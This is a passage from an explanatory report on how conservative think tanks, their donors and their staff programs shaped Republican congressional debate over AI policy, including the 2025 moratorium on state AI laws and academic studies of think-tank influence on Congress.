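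Thierer probably helped make a moratorium one of the options Republicans considered, and he may have given Cruz a name for it. There is no good evidence that he changed what Guthrie, Cruz or Obernolte wanted. A member or staffer could settle the question by saying where the committee got the idea, but none has done so publicly.

### What the count of 1,000 bills includes

Supporters of the moratorium often cited the number of AI bills in state legislatures. Thierer's 2024 article mentioned more than 700 federal and state proposals. His April 2025 comment put the total at over 900 in the first three months of that year, compared with 743 in all of 2024. He and Kevin Frazier then reported more than 1,000 by the end of May. Thierer warned of the "Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks" in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*.

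These figures probably come from MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* lists 635 state bills and 107 bills in Congress for 2024, a total of 742, one fewer than Thierer's number. He gave that number in a passage about state and local activity, so a reader could easily read it as a count of state bills alone.

MultiState also defines an AI bill broadly. Its count includes bills that create study committees, fund AI education or regulate self-driving cars and facial recognition. It also includes "right to compute" laws and regulatory sandboxes, which Thierer recommends to states, so a legislature that followed R Street's advice would have added to the number R Street cited as a sign of danger.

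Some of this detail disappeared as the number spread. Frazier and Thierer wrote of "AI-related" bills and said most, but not all, were in the states. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* described about 1,000 "regulatory AI bills enacted or pending" in states and localities, a much more alarming claim. Darrell Issa cited the number in his opening remarks at the Judiciary hearing in September 2025, though he could have heard it from almost anyone by then.

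Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, reviewed the bills in *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”*. He found that roughly 40 percent were not really about AI. Of the rest, about 90 percent placed no specific requirements on AI developers, which leaves around 60 of every 1,000 bills. Adler doubted that more than about 40 a year mattered for frontier AI. Dean Ball, who generally worries about state overregulation, also thought that only a few dozen were substantive regulation, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025).

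Most bills also fail. In MultiState's final count for 2025, states enacted 145 of 1,208 AI bills, or 12 percent. The Consumer Federation, using a different database, found that 62 percent of enacted AI bills came from states that Trump won in 2024. This finding weakens the claim that Democratic states created the patchwork, although such a tally gives a task force in Idaho the same weight as a liability law in California.

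A few dozen serious bills could still cause trouble for a company that has to follow all of them. When Obsolete's author asked for state laws that conflict, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation, but did not name two laws that a company could not obey at the same time. The differing definitions support a complaint about legal costs, which is more modest than the image of 1,000 bills closing in on developers.

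### Why the Senate removed it

The moratorium was in danger well before the final night. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so four of them could remove it if every Democrat joined them. Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky reportedly signed a letter asking Majority Leader John Thune to take it out. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota and Rick Scott of Florida had expressed concerns, and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin wanted states to be free to experiment.

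Opponents outside the Senate included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general from both parties, and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium, for now*. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, cited AI child-safety laws he had signed. Heritage and its lobbying arm opposed the moratorium, as did the House Freedom Caucus and the activists Mike Davis and Steve Bannon. The Institute for Family Studies contributed its June poll.

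Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House AI adviser David Sacks publicly supported Cruz. American Edge, a group that Meta finances, helped by buying more than $1 million of advertising. Cruz's committee circulated endorsements from conservatives, startups and trade associations, including the National Association of Manufacturers.

Blackburn's reversal decided the outcome, and it offers the strongest evidence that outside groups affected a vote. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that after she agreed to the five-year compromise, advocates argued that a loophole in it would strip Tennessee of its AI protections for children and artists. She then abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in an amendment to strike the provision. She said the moratorium could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and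 conservatives," and that Congress should first pass its own protections for children and privacy.

Her explanation matches what the advocates had told her. But she had opposed the moratorium from the beginning, and Tennessee has a large music industry and a law against AI copies of singers' voices. The advocates may only have shown her that the compromise would not protect what she already cared about. They were also not all on the right, since labor unions and consumer groups were making similar arguments.

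Bannon's circle claims more of the credit. Grace Chong, who works for his show, *War Room*, said the show played a key role in getting Blackburn to drop the deal, according to *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Davis told the Associated Press that he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. Both were describing their own importance, but Trump's behavior is consistent with Davis's account. The president never took a specific public position on the moratorium, as Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) points out, and this made it easier for Republican senators to oppose Cruz.

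The evidence about Heritage is thinner. Its analysts warned in June that the Senate text endangered all of the states' broadband money, and the parliamentarian soon reexamined that point. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards, and other groups raised the same objection. The Associated Press names Heritage among the opponents without linking it to any senator's vote. Heritage most plausibly contributed by reassuring Republicans that they could vote against the moratorium and remain good conservatives, but this is hard to confirm unless a senator says so.

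The 99-to-1 vote exaggerates how unpopular the idea was. Cruz voted to remove the provision, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025), although he still supported a moratorium. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it, but he was opposing every amendment on principle, according to the LessWrong post. Once Blackburn had withdrawn her support and the provision was going to lose, its supporters gained nothing by defending it. Alvarez, who opposed the moratorium, also warns against concluding from the vote that nearly every senator rejected preemption. She attributes the result to poor drafting and the effort to fit the plan into a budget bill.

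Thierer thought Republican hostility toward large technology companies was decisive. Concern about catastrophic risk played little part, although the moratorium would have blocked the state laws that dealt most with that risk. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia was an exception. She had voted for the bill in May, but wrote that she would not vote for "the development of skynet and the rise of the machines" and promised to oppose the bill if it came back to the House with the moratorium intact.

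## Private briefings, staff moves and funding

Hearings and letters leave a public record, but think tanks also reach Republican offices through private meetings, evening classes and calls between former colleagues. Congressional staff regularly asked the R Street Institute's experts for briefings in 2025, according to its *Impact Report 2025*, and Adam Thierer briefed policymakers and staff during the moratorium debate. R Street takes credit for "originating the idea of an AI moratorium" but does not say which offices Thierer briefed or when. A dated list of those meetings would show more about R Street's influence than Thierer's testimony does.

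Congressional offices do not have to publish the names of people who brief them. Organizations that lobby file quarterly disclosures, but these identify the chamber contacted rather than the member, and they can leave out briefings that count as education. Members and staff must disclose trips that private groups pay for, so a privately funded retreat outside Washington should appear in those disclosures. None of the think tanks covered here appears to have published a guest list or agenda for a member retreat on AI.

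### Courses for congressional staff

The R Street Institute scheduled its second AI course for congressional staff on six Thursday evenings between June 18 and July 23, 2026. Each session was to begin with drinks near the Capitol and continue with an off-the-record presentation and discussion. *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* invites policy staff from both chambers to study AI "through a market-oriented lens." The sample syllabus covers regulation, cybersecurity and national security, elections and free speech, energy, and public health. It has no session on losing control of AI, although the national security evening could have included it.

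The session on regulation took place on June 25, while the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic was still in force. Thierer had publicly attacked that order, but the session was off the record, so outsiders cannot know what R Street's scholars told the staff about it. R Street has not published attendance figures.

FAI discloses more about its course, which it announced in early 2025 as a six-week fellowship, according to its *Quarterly Update Q1 2025* (2025), and later extended to eight weeks. FAI's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* offered 20 places for summer 2026. Fellows spend two to four hours a week on lunches, dinners and reading, attend a weekend retreat, and write a two-page policy memo with a mentor's help. They can receive $1,500 if their employer's ethics rules allow it.

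FAI names 38 fellows from the first two cohorts, 15 of whom work in Congress. Three work for the Senate Commerce Committee, including its general counsel, Robert Smith. Others work for House Energy and Commerce, House Science, and Republican members including Senators Josh Hawley, Todd Young and Eric Schmitt. Seven more work at Heritage, AFPI, AEI or Hudson, so the course also introduces congressional staff to people at rival think tanks.

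This is good evidence of access, but not of influence. Hannah So, legislative director for Representative Laurel Lee, took the course in winter 2026. Lee had asked Thierer about strengthening the federal AI testing center the previous September, so the course cannot explain her questions. Fellows evidently do not have to share FAI's alliances either. One of them, Aiden Buzzetti, is president of the Bull Moose Project, a populist group. Its report *The $43 Billion Machine* accuses AI safety donors of running "captive think tanks," and FAI has taken money from the largest of those donors.

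The course gives little formal attention to catastrophic risk. It covers AI basics, national security, energy, competition with China, jobs, and "Safety & Family," which is about AI's effects on children. FAI renamed the program the *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship* for its next cohort, in winter 2027, but kept the same topics. Fellows in that cohort may still hear about loss of control from one of the speakers, Sam Hammond, who told House Oversight that it was his biggest concern. The other speakers include the chief technology officer of the defense contractor Palantir and the White House's senior director for cyber policy.

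The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which is not a conservative group, pays fellows' salaries while they work in government. It has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Heritage has also recruited from the program. Horizon's first $2.9 million came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety work and is backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

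Senator Jim Banks of Indiana hosted a Horizon fellow before introducing the GAIN AI Act in 2025. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. A critic at the Project on Government Oversight called such placements a conflict of interest. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that the host office decides what a fellow works on. Some of Horizon's fellows have written against apocalyptic claims about AI.

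Senator Ted Cruz objected to a similar arrangement in federal agencies in 2024. He wrote that donor-funded AI fellows might be shaping policy to benefit their funders, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Cruz now chairs the committee that employs three of FAI's fellows. FAI's course is part-time and its stipend is small, so the conflict of interest is weaker than when a donor pays someone's whole salary. But an office that wants to know who funds an adviser should also ask who funds any course the adviser takes.

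### Dean Ball's path

Dean Ball has held jobs or titles at several of these think tanks, the White House and OpenAI, most of them within a 15-month period.

| Date | Position |
|---|---|
| Before April 2025 | Posts at the Hoover Institution, the Manhattan Institute and the Mercatus Center, among others |
| April 2025 | Joins the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy |
| July 23, 2025 | The White House releases the AI Action Plan |
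| August 11, 2025 | Returns to FAI as a senior fellow |
| October 15, 2025 | AFPI names him a visiting fellow on its new AI team |
| March 10, 2026 | Heritage names him a visiting fellow |
| July 6, 2026 | Due to start as OpenAI's head of Strategic Futures, while remaining a non-resident fellow at FAI |

Ball describes himself in his *Biography* as the "primary staff drafter" of the AI Action Plan. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) announcement that credited the plan as an inspiration also introduced Ball as a member of the team, which helps to explain how some ideas moved from the plan to AFPI. *Dean Ball*, a critical profile from the Revolving Door Project, a left-leaning watchdog, also calls him the main architect of the president's order on exporting American AI, a program that AFPI now wants to expand.

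The same is true of the August 2026 letter on chip controls, in which Hammond and the other signers quoted the Action Plan. Ball was by then a non-resident fellow at FAI, where Hammond works. Quoting the plan was still fair because the administration had adopted it, but the plan and FAI don't give a congressional leader two wholly independent sources for the same advice.

Ball's titles don't reliably indicate what his hosts believe. In September 2025 he spoke on a panel at the National Conservatism Conference with Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies and Tim Estes, who later became chairman of the Alliance for a Better Future. In WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*, Brad Littlejohn of American Compass described the panel's overall tone as wary. Ball warned that "a tiny error could send us down a deeply wrong path." Yet he has often supported preemption, which the Alliance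 was founded to oppose unless it includes federal protections.

Heritage appointed Ball nine months after its analysts campaigned against the 2025 moratorium. The Heritage Foundation quoted its executive vice president, Derrick Morgan, as saying that Ball would help it develop "a principled approach" to AI. This suggests that Heritage wanted his advice on a policy it was still forming, but it doesn't show that Heritage had accepted his view of preemption.

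The move to OpenAI matters more to offices that ask Ball for advice. He wrote in *That Untravell'd World* that his new team works on catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, and effects on the labor market. Its remit includes proposals for legislation. FAI's leaders welcomed the move as "closer to an expansion of our relationship than an exit" (Graves and Bodach 2026, *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*). But an office that asks Ball about AI law now hears from someone who is both an FAI fellow and an OpenAI executive. OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project.

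An office could easily have missed the change. In mid-July, the Heritage Foundation's *Dean Ball* profile still listed his FAI fellowship and his White House work, but not OpenAI.

Ball supported preemption and opposed California's SB 1047 before OpenAI hired him, so the company did not need to pay him to take those positions. In June, the month he announced the move, he also criticized the government for restricting the models of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. That criticism went against OpenAI's short-term commercial interest, though OpenAI had reason to fear that officials might treat its own models the same way. Jason Kwon, the OpenAI executive Ball reports to, told Axios that "we won't always agree on everything" (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026).

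Ball has continued to criticize the AI industry. In an October lecture, he urged the audience to reject the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably replace humans as the force behind society, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). A better test of his independence will be whether he publicly opposes OpenAI on a bill that would cost it money.

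### Other moves between think tanks and government

AFPI recruited much of its AI team from Congress. Yusuf Mahmood had been a law clerk for Senator Todd Young. Shea Throckmorton had worked for the House Foreign Affairs Committee and Senator Bill Hagerty of Tennessee, and took FAI's course after joining AFPI. Throckmorton left the committee before it approved the chip bills in 2026, but he would still know whom to call there. Steve Chartan of Heritage Action has a similar advantage with Senator Cruz's office, where he was chief of staff.

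FAI has more links to the executive branch. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, once sat on FAI's board, and its president organized a letter to the Senate supporting his nomination. The Revolving Door Project names four other former FAI people in the administration, two of them at the State Department. Alexei Bulazel went to the National Security Council and now speaks in FAI's course. Sophia Brown-Heidenreich, who directed FAI's AI policy team, became a senior adviser at CAISI, the government's testing center for AI models.

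Brown-Heidenreich's job gives FAI a knowledgeable contact at an agency whose budget and role FAI's scholars want to expand. Her move may not be why they want this, since both organizations are likely to employ people who think the government should test AI models.

AI safety organizations also have personnel links to conservative think tanks. GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI governance, says in its *U.S. AI Policy Program* that people connected with it have worked at Heritage and FAI. FAI's AI team mentors researchers through MATS, a training program in AI safety. MATS's *FAI AI Team* lists "Conservative / center-right AI talent development and rapid placement" among the subjects the team offers.

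Heritage has both gained and lost contacts. Dozens of its staff left after its president, Kevin Roberts, defended Tucker Carlson's friendly interview with a white nationalist in October 2025. *A rift in MAGA has top Heritage Foundation officials leaving* (OPB, 2025) reports that former vice president Mike Pence's think tank, Advancing American Freedom, hired leaders from Heritage's legal, economic and data teams. In *What the Crackup of the Heritage Foundation Says About the Post-Trump Right* (Zerofsky, 2026), longtime employees said their usual partners in congressional offices no longer wanted to be publicly associated with Heritage. Heritage counts 290 alumni in the Trump administration and calls its critics among former staff "self-serving."

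None of the departures Zerofsky describes was about AI, but congressional staffers need someone to call with questions about a policy paper. When Swanson took over Heritage's technology center in June 2026, the organization had lost 293 people since 2021, so some offices that once relied on Heritage may have had no familiar contact there.

### Who pays

Outsiders cannot calculate how much of these groups' AI work each donor funds. A charity does not have to name its donors on its public tax return, Form 990. A private foundation must list the grants it makes on its own return, so researchers can find its gifts there. Technology companies and wealthy individuals have no similar duty, so foundation money is easier to find than company money and can look more important than it is.

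The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) publishes an unusually long donor list. It includes Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support AI safety work, alongside conservative foundations and Stand Together Trust, part of Charles Koch's network. FAI's corporate supporters and event sponsors include Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, but FAI does not disclose how much they gave. It refuses money from foreign governments and from firms with substantial ties to China.

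More detail is public about the safety grants. Open Philanthropy gave FAI $552,500 in June 2023 for policy research and advocacy "intended to improve AI safety," according to Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation*. It gave another $423,500 in July 2024, which Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* describes as an "exit grant," a final payment as the donor ends its support. The two grants total $976,000.

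Other large gifts had little to do with AI. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation gave FAI $1.7 million for a project on reforming the federal government (Packard Foundation, *The Foundation for American Innovation*). The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation gave general support under its program on strengthening Congress (Hewlett Foundation, *Foundation for American Innovation*). Adding these sums to the safety grants would exaggerate how much left-leaning donors spent on FAI's AI policy work.

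American Compass depends more on a few foundations. Hewlett gave it $3.76 million between 2020 and 2024, about 40 percent of all its contributions, according to an analysis of tax filings by Pinpoint Policy Institute (2026), a group on the right that is hostile to American Compass. Hewlett, the Omidyar Network and the Rockefeller Foundation together supplied about 65 percent of its contributions in 2024. Most of that money was for general operations, and none of it was specifically for AI.

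| Organization | Donors on public record | Money known to be for AI |
|---|---|---|
| FAI | Safety funders, conservative and liberal foundations, Koch-backed Stand Together Trust, AI companies | $976,000 from Open Philanthropy, 2023-2024 |
| American Compass | Hewlett, Omidyar, Rockefeller and others | None identified |
| R Street | Google, Walton Family Foundation, Annie E. Casey Foundation, Energy Foundation | None identified |
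| Heritage | Google, at some point since 2010 | None identified |
| AEI | No public breakdown for its AI work | None identified |
| Abundance Institute | No public breakdown for its AI work | None identified |

The R Street entry comes from LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people and organizations. It does not show that Google still funds R Street or that Google paid for Thierer's work. The source for Google's gift to Heritage is Tech Transparency Project's *Google and the Koch Network*, which found that Google had given to at least 32 policy groups and universities that the Koch network also funded. The blanks for AEI and the Abundance Institute mean only that outsiders cannot see who pays for their AI work.

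The Koch network has ideological and commercial reasons to care about AI policy. It backs Americans for Prosperity, which organized the January 2026 letter supporting preemption. Koch, Inc. uses AI in its factories and said in 2025 that its real estate arm had begun building data centers, according to DeSmog's *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show* (2025). Koch's foundation has given millions to the Mercatus Center, where Ball once worked and Thierer spent 12 years.

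### Does money decide the position?

A donor can pay a think tank to adopt a view, or help one that already holds the view hire more people. Tax returns don't distinguish between the two, but the timing of the think tank's positions can help. If the donor paid for the view, the think tank's position should change after the money arrives or drift back when it stops. Otherwise, the position should exist before the grant and outlast it.

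Thierer's career fits the second explanation. He worked at Cato, Heritage and Mercatus before R Street, according to the Federalist Society, and has opposed technology regulation for much of that time. Google may well like what he writes, but it did not have to persuade him. The Koch network's opposition to regulation also predates its data centers. Brody (2020) reported in *The Koch political network has given itself a new job* that the network was already advising technology firms on how to resist Washington in January 2020. But Koch, Inc. announced a partnership with an AI software company that same year, so Koch's political and business interests are hard to separate completely.

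In September 2025, 14 months after Open Philanthropy's last recorded AI grant to FAI, an exit grant, Hammond asked Congress to fund research on controlling AI. His concern outlasted that source of money, although other safety donors may have continued to support FAI. Writing by him on loss of control from before the first grant, in June 2023, would be stronger evidence that his concern didn't depend on the funding.

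In supporting the Chip Security Act, Hammond opposed some of FAI's donors. OpenAI and Google's parent company have both supported FAI, and their trade group argued against the bill. But effective altruists also fund FAI, and many of them favor chip controls. Because FAI's donors disagree about AI, almost any position it takes will please some of them, so a match between one donor's views and one paper is weak evidence of donor influence.

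Zach Graves, FAI's president, told Lucas (2026), for *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, that no funder supplies more than 10 percent of FAI's revenue and that its work shapes funders' thinking, "not the other way around." The 10 percent figure may be right for 2026, after FAI had grown quickly. It would be harder to defend for 2024, when the exit grant alone equaled about 11 percent of the $3.7 million operating budget that Impala's *The Foundation for American Innovation* reports. This comparison is rough because FAI may have spread the grant over several years.

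Heritage opposed the 2025 moratorium even though Google, a past donor, had asked for some form of preemption. Google may have stopped giving long before, which makes this weaker evidence that Heritage acts independently of its donors. Carlson told Zerofsky that Heritage's staff "do what their donors want," but he was talking about Israel and taxes and gave no example involving AI. Roberts did not respond to the charge.

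American Compass takes money from Hewlett, a major donor to Planned Parenthood, while promoting a socially conservative view of the family. Hewlett's funding evidently does not depend on agreement about everything. Hewlett probably supports American Compass because both distrust free-market economics, and it would have little reason to continue if Oren Cass changed his mind about that. A donor can therefore restrain a think tank without asking for a particular paper. R Street acknowledges that "no research organization is entirely free from outside influence." It says that it lets scholars direct its research agenda and that it reviews coalitions before joining them.

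A donor who doubles the staff of a like-minded think tank doesn't change anyone's opinion, but the committee will hear that opinion twice as often. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) nearly tripled its headcount in 2025 and sent "dozens" of people through its talent programs, according to its *Quarterly Update Q4 2025* (2025). In March 2026 it launched a lobbying arm, FAI Action. More money for safety research, from Coefficient Giving or anyone else, would similarly affect how often Republican staff hear about loss of control.

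Campaign groups deserve the same scrutiny. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards among Republicans, does not disclose its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out that the group's industry-backed opponent, the super PAC Leading the Future, does. Congressional offices concerned about industry money can therefore look up who funds the super PAC.

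Politicians can influence think tanks too, sometimes more directly than donors do. Richard Reinsch, a former Heritage employee, told Zerofsky that managers made him delete a post criticizing a Senate bill in 2023. He said he later learned that Heritage had softened its stance because JD Vance, then a senator, was a co-sponsor. The bill had nothing to do with AI, and the account is Reinsch's alone. Still, when a Heritage paper agrees with a Republican leader, the leader may have influenced Heritage.

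## What academic studies show about think tanks and Congress

Political scientists have tracked think tanks in Congress over several decades by counting witnesses, citations and shared phrases. Most of their data predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and none of the studies discussed here measures how right-of-center think tanks affect AI policy. The studies do show how committees usually choose their advisers and why it is hard to prove that advice changed a member's mind.

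### Whom committees invite

In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You identified 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. Federal officials made up about 25 percent of the witnesses, and think tanks and universities, which they group together, made up 8.45 percent.

House committees invite relatively more of these researchers when a hearing isn't about a specific bill. Ban and colleagues reason that a chair who has not yet committed to a bill can use the hearing to learn about the subject. Once there is a bill, the chair needs to know who will support or oppose it, and invites more witnesses from unions, trade associations and membership groups. A think tank scholar therefore has the best chance of an invitation before there is a bill. The September 2025 hearings where Hammond and Thierer testified fit this pattern, since both had a broad theme.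 But a chair may have made up his mind even without a bill, as Issa had before Thierer spoke.

When the president's party does not hold the House, the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities rises by about two percentage points, from an average of 9.3 percent, and the share from federal agencies falls by 2.6 points. If this pattern holds in January 2027, House committees will hear from more researchers. Fewer of them may come from the right once Democrats hold the chairs, but the study does not measure witnesses' politics.

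Counting think tank and university witnesses together may also hide a shift between the two groups. In 1995 the new Republican majority abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science. Relative to other committees, the share of research witnesses then fell by at least 24 percent at House Energy and Commerce and House Science, the two committees that had relied on the office most. Fagan (2020), in *Information Wars*, counted partisan think tanks separately and found that their testimony across Congress rose sharply in the same two years. From 1973 to 2016, witnesses from Harvard, Stanford and Yale fell from 0.07 to 0.03 per hearing. The decline at the two committees could therefore combine a drop in professors with a smaller rise in partisan scholars, although Fagan's figures are not broken down by committee.

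Fagan thinks Republicans wanted to replace neutral experts who might give them unwelcome answers. Tevi Troy, a former White House aide, objects in a review of Fagan's later book, *The Thinkers*, that conservatives went to think tanks to continue their scholarly work because universities had become inhospitable to them (Troy, in *White Paper Trail*). If Troy is right, a Republican committee may call a think tank scholar simply because conservative experts work at think tanks.

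Members sometimes use these witnesses to grandstand rather than to learn. In *Scientists in Congress*, Ban, Park and You examined hearing transcripts from 1997 to 2018 and found that both parties grandstand more when they question researchers, particularly those from think tanks. Republicans grandstand more than Democrats and ask fewer analytical questions. Mace's questions to Hammond about the chip bills did not fit that pattern.

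There is less research on AI hearings specifically. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes themes in the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024. Its witness list includes Sam Altman of OpenAI and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The list is grouped by sector, such as technology, academia and media, rather than by political leaning.

### Whom committees cite

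Committee documents provide the clearest evidence that party guides the choice of think tank. Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, studied more than 49,000 House and Senate committee documents from 1998 to 2021. Committees drew more on right-leaning think tanks under Republican control and more on left-leaning ones under Democratic control. The pattern was stronger in the House.

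Kim and colleagues also found that left-leaning think tanks cited each other about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, while right-leaning think tanks cited each other a little more than twice as often as they cited left-leaning ones. A Republican office is therefore somewhat more likely to find the other side's research in a conservative paper than a Democratic office is in a liberal one, though such citations are rare in both.

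In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, published in *Science* in April 2025, Furnas, LaPira and Wang found that documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite at least one scientific publication as those from right-leaning ones. Documents from Democratic committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to do so as those from Republican committees. When a committee switched from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science an average of 196 more times in the next two-year Congress.

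Left-of-center and right-of-center think tanks also cite different science on the same subject. Furnas and colleagues compared two papers on the minimum wage, one from each side. Together they cited 62 scientific papers, only one of which appeared in both. The left-of-center paper cited research on who gains and loses income, and the other cited research on lost jobs. Two papers on AI could likewise give an office opposite impressions while both citing sound research, one on catastrophic misuse and the other on the cost of regulation.

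Citations are an imperfect measure of how much a committee uses evidence, because it can cite a study for show or learn from an official or engineer without citing any science. The same article reports a survey of about 3,500 people in and around government, including congressional staffers, lobbyists, judges and executives. Among Democrats, 96.0 percent at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 63.7 percent of Republicans. Only 9.9 percent of Republicans trusted them completely.

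The article reports levels of trust in scientists and scientific organizations, but not in think tanks. Its findings are consistent with the idea that a Republican staffer would take a warning about losing control of AI more seriously from Hammond than from a professor, but testing this would require giving staffers the same warning from different sources.

### Whether think tanks move their party

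Fagan's research makes the strongest case that think tanks change what parties want. It covers two conservative think tanks, Heritage and AEI, and two liberal ones, the Center for American Progress and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. Fagan measured polarization as the distance between the two parties' average scores on a standard scale that places members of Congress according to their votes.

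Between 1973 and 2016, Heritage's revenue and polarization rose together, with a correlation of 0.98. Any two things that grow steadily for forty years will correlate, so Fagan removed the long-term trend from each and compared the remaining ups and downs. Heritage's revenue still accounted for 37 percent of the variation in polarization. Fagan then did the same with 856 appearances by witnesses from the four think tanks. More testimony in one Congress was associated with more polarization in the next, accounting for 21 percent of the variation, but had no relationship with polarization in the same Congress.

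That order would be expected if think tanks persuaded members. But the data cover only 22 Congresses, and a single upheaval, such as the Republican takeover in 1995, could explain much of the result. Fagan considers the evidence on timing suggestive rather than convincing.

*Elite Polarization and Partisan Think Tanks* (Fagan, 2022) later concluded that the correlation was so close that other forces were probably polarizing politics through think tanks. In a podcast interview, *How think tanks drive polarization and policy* (Grossmann, 2024), Fagan explained that donors, interest groups and regional shifts in party support created demand for more conservative policies, and think tanks supplied proposals to meet it. On this account, a party that already wants less regulation may still need someone to work out a plan, as Thierer did with the learning period.

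A think tank's plan can also be useful to its political opponents. In the late 1980s, Heritage developed a proposal to require everyone to buy health insurance, which it intended as a conservative alternative to government insurance. Democrats later built the Affordable Care Act around the same framework, and Heritage opposed the act.

Fagan found that think tanks rarely decide what Congress works on. Of the four think tanks he studied, only Heritage timed its reports to match the congressional agenda. The four also wrote little about science and technology, an area where the parties were not very polarized. The study did not cover R Street, the Abundance Institute or FAI, which do much of the right's work on AI, so its findings may not apply to them.

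The parties disagreed most on the issues that received the most attention from think tanks, but here too, the attention could be either a cause or a result of the disagreement. Fagan writes in *A polarized Congress relies more on party-aligned think tanks* that committees call more witnesses from these think tanks as an issue becomes more polarized. If Republicans and Democrats divide further over AI while think tanks testify about it more often, researchers will need to establish which happened first.

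Climate change is the closest precedent in Fagan's work for a dispute about AI risk. In their 2008 platform, Republicans called for "measured and reasonable steps" to reduce the effect of carbon emissions. In 2012, they opposed limiting emissions through tradable permits. Fagan attributes much of this change to conservative think tanks, which questioned the science or warned that action would be ruinously expensive. In one estimate, Heritage assumed that wind and solar power would cost as much in 2020 as in 2010, and overestimated their cost by a factor of about eight.

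Grossmann asked whether fossil fuel companies were the real cause. Fagan replied that other oil producers, such as Kazakhstan, accept climate science, but conceded that think tanks may have been "pushing on an open door" with conservatives who did not want a large government program. The same doubt applies to AI, because a Republican who dislikes new regulation has a reason to welcome Swanson's claim that safety advocates exaggerate, whether or not the evidence for it is good.

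### Separating persuasion from selection

The main obstacle to measuring influence is that offices seek out groups that already agree with them. *Partisan Policy Networks* (Albert 2025) describes policymaking by networks of allies who share goals and trust one another. *Using Ideas As My Maps* (Lerner 2017) found that think tanks also position themselves ideologically to gain influence in Congress. An office and a think tank may therefore agree because the office chose a like-minded think tank, or because the think tank adjusted its advice to suit the office.

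Suppose that 50 of 100 Republican offices accept a briefing on why Congress should preempt state AI laws. Afterward, 40 of the briefed offices support preemption, compared with 20 of the other 50. The briefing appears to have raised support by 40 percentage points. But if 37 of the briefed offices already supported preemption, and the other group did not change, support rose by three offices, or 6 points. The other 34 points were there before the briefing, because offices that already supported preemption were more likely to accept it.

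A randomized experiment would remove this problem. A think tank could randomly choose half of the offices that asked for a briefing, brief them before a vote, and brief the rest afterward. The two halves should start out with similar views, so a later difference would be evidence of persuasion. FAI could similarly admit staffers to its fellowship by lottery whenever qualified applicants outnumber places. It would need to combine several years of results, because each class is small.

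An experiment that briefs only half of the offices would be difficult to run in Congress, partly because staffers talk to each other and the unbriefed half would soon hear the arguments. There are also few offices to study. If 270 Republican offices took part and half would have supported the bill without a briefing, the briefing would have to raise support by about 17 percentage points for researchers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. One evening with a think tank scholar would probably raise support by less than that. Researchers would have a better chance of detecting effects on more modest outcomes, such as whether staffers could explain the arguments or which questions they drafted for a hearing.

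Researchers can also study influence through staff turnover. If an adviser with ties to a think tank leaves and the member stays, a change in the office's bills or questions could show what the adviser contributed. But the member may have replaced the adviser because the member's own views had changed. Departures with an unrelated cause, such as those from Heritage after the Carlson interview, are more useful. A researcher could compare congressional offices that lost their usual contact at Heritage with offices that kept theirs.

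Such a study would need records of who spoke to whom, and offices do not publish these. The controversy may also have led some offices to avoid Heritage altogether, so a change in their behavior could reflect embarrassment rather than the loss of an adviser. Furnas and colleagues faced a similar problem when they studied committees that changed party control. They checked whether citations had begun to shift before the change, which would have suggested another cause, and found that they had not.

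### Matching text and dates

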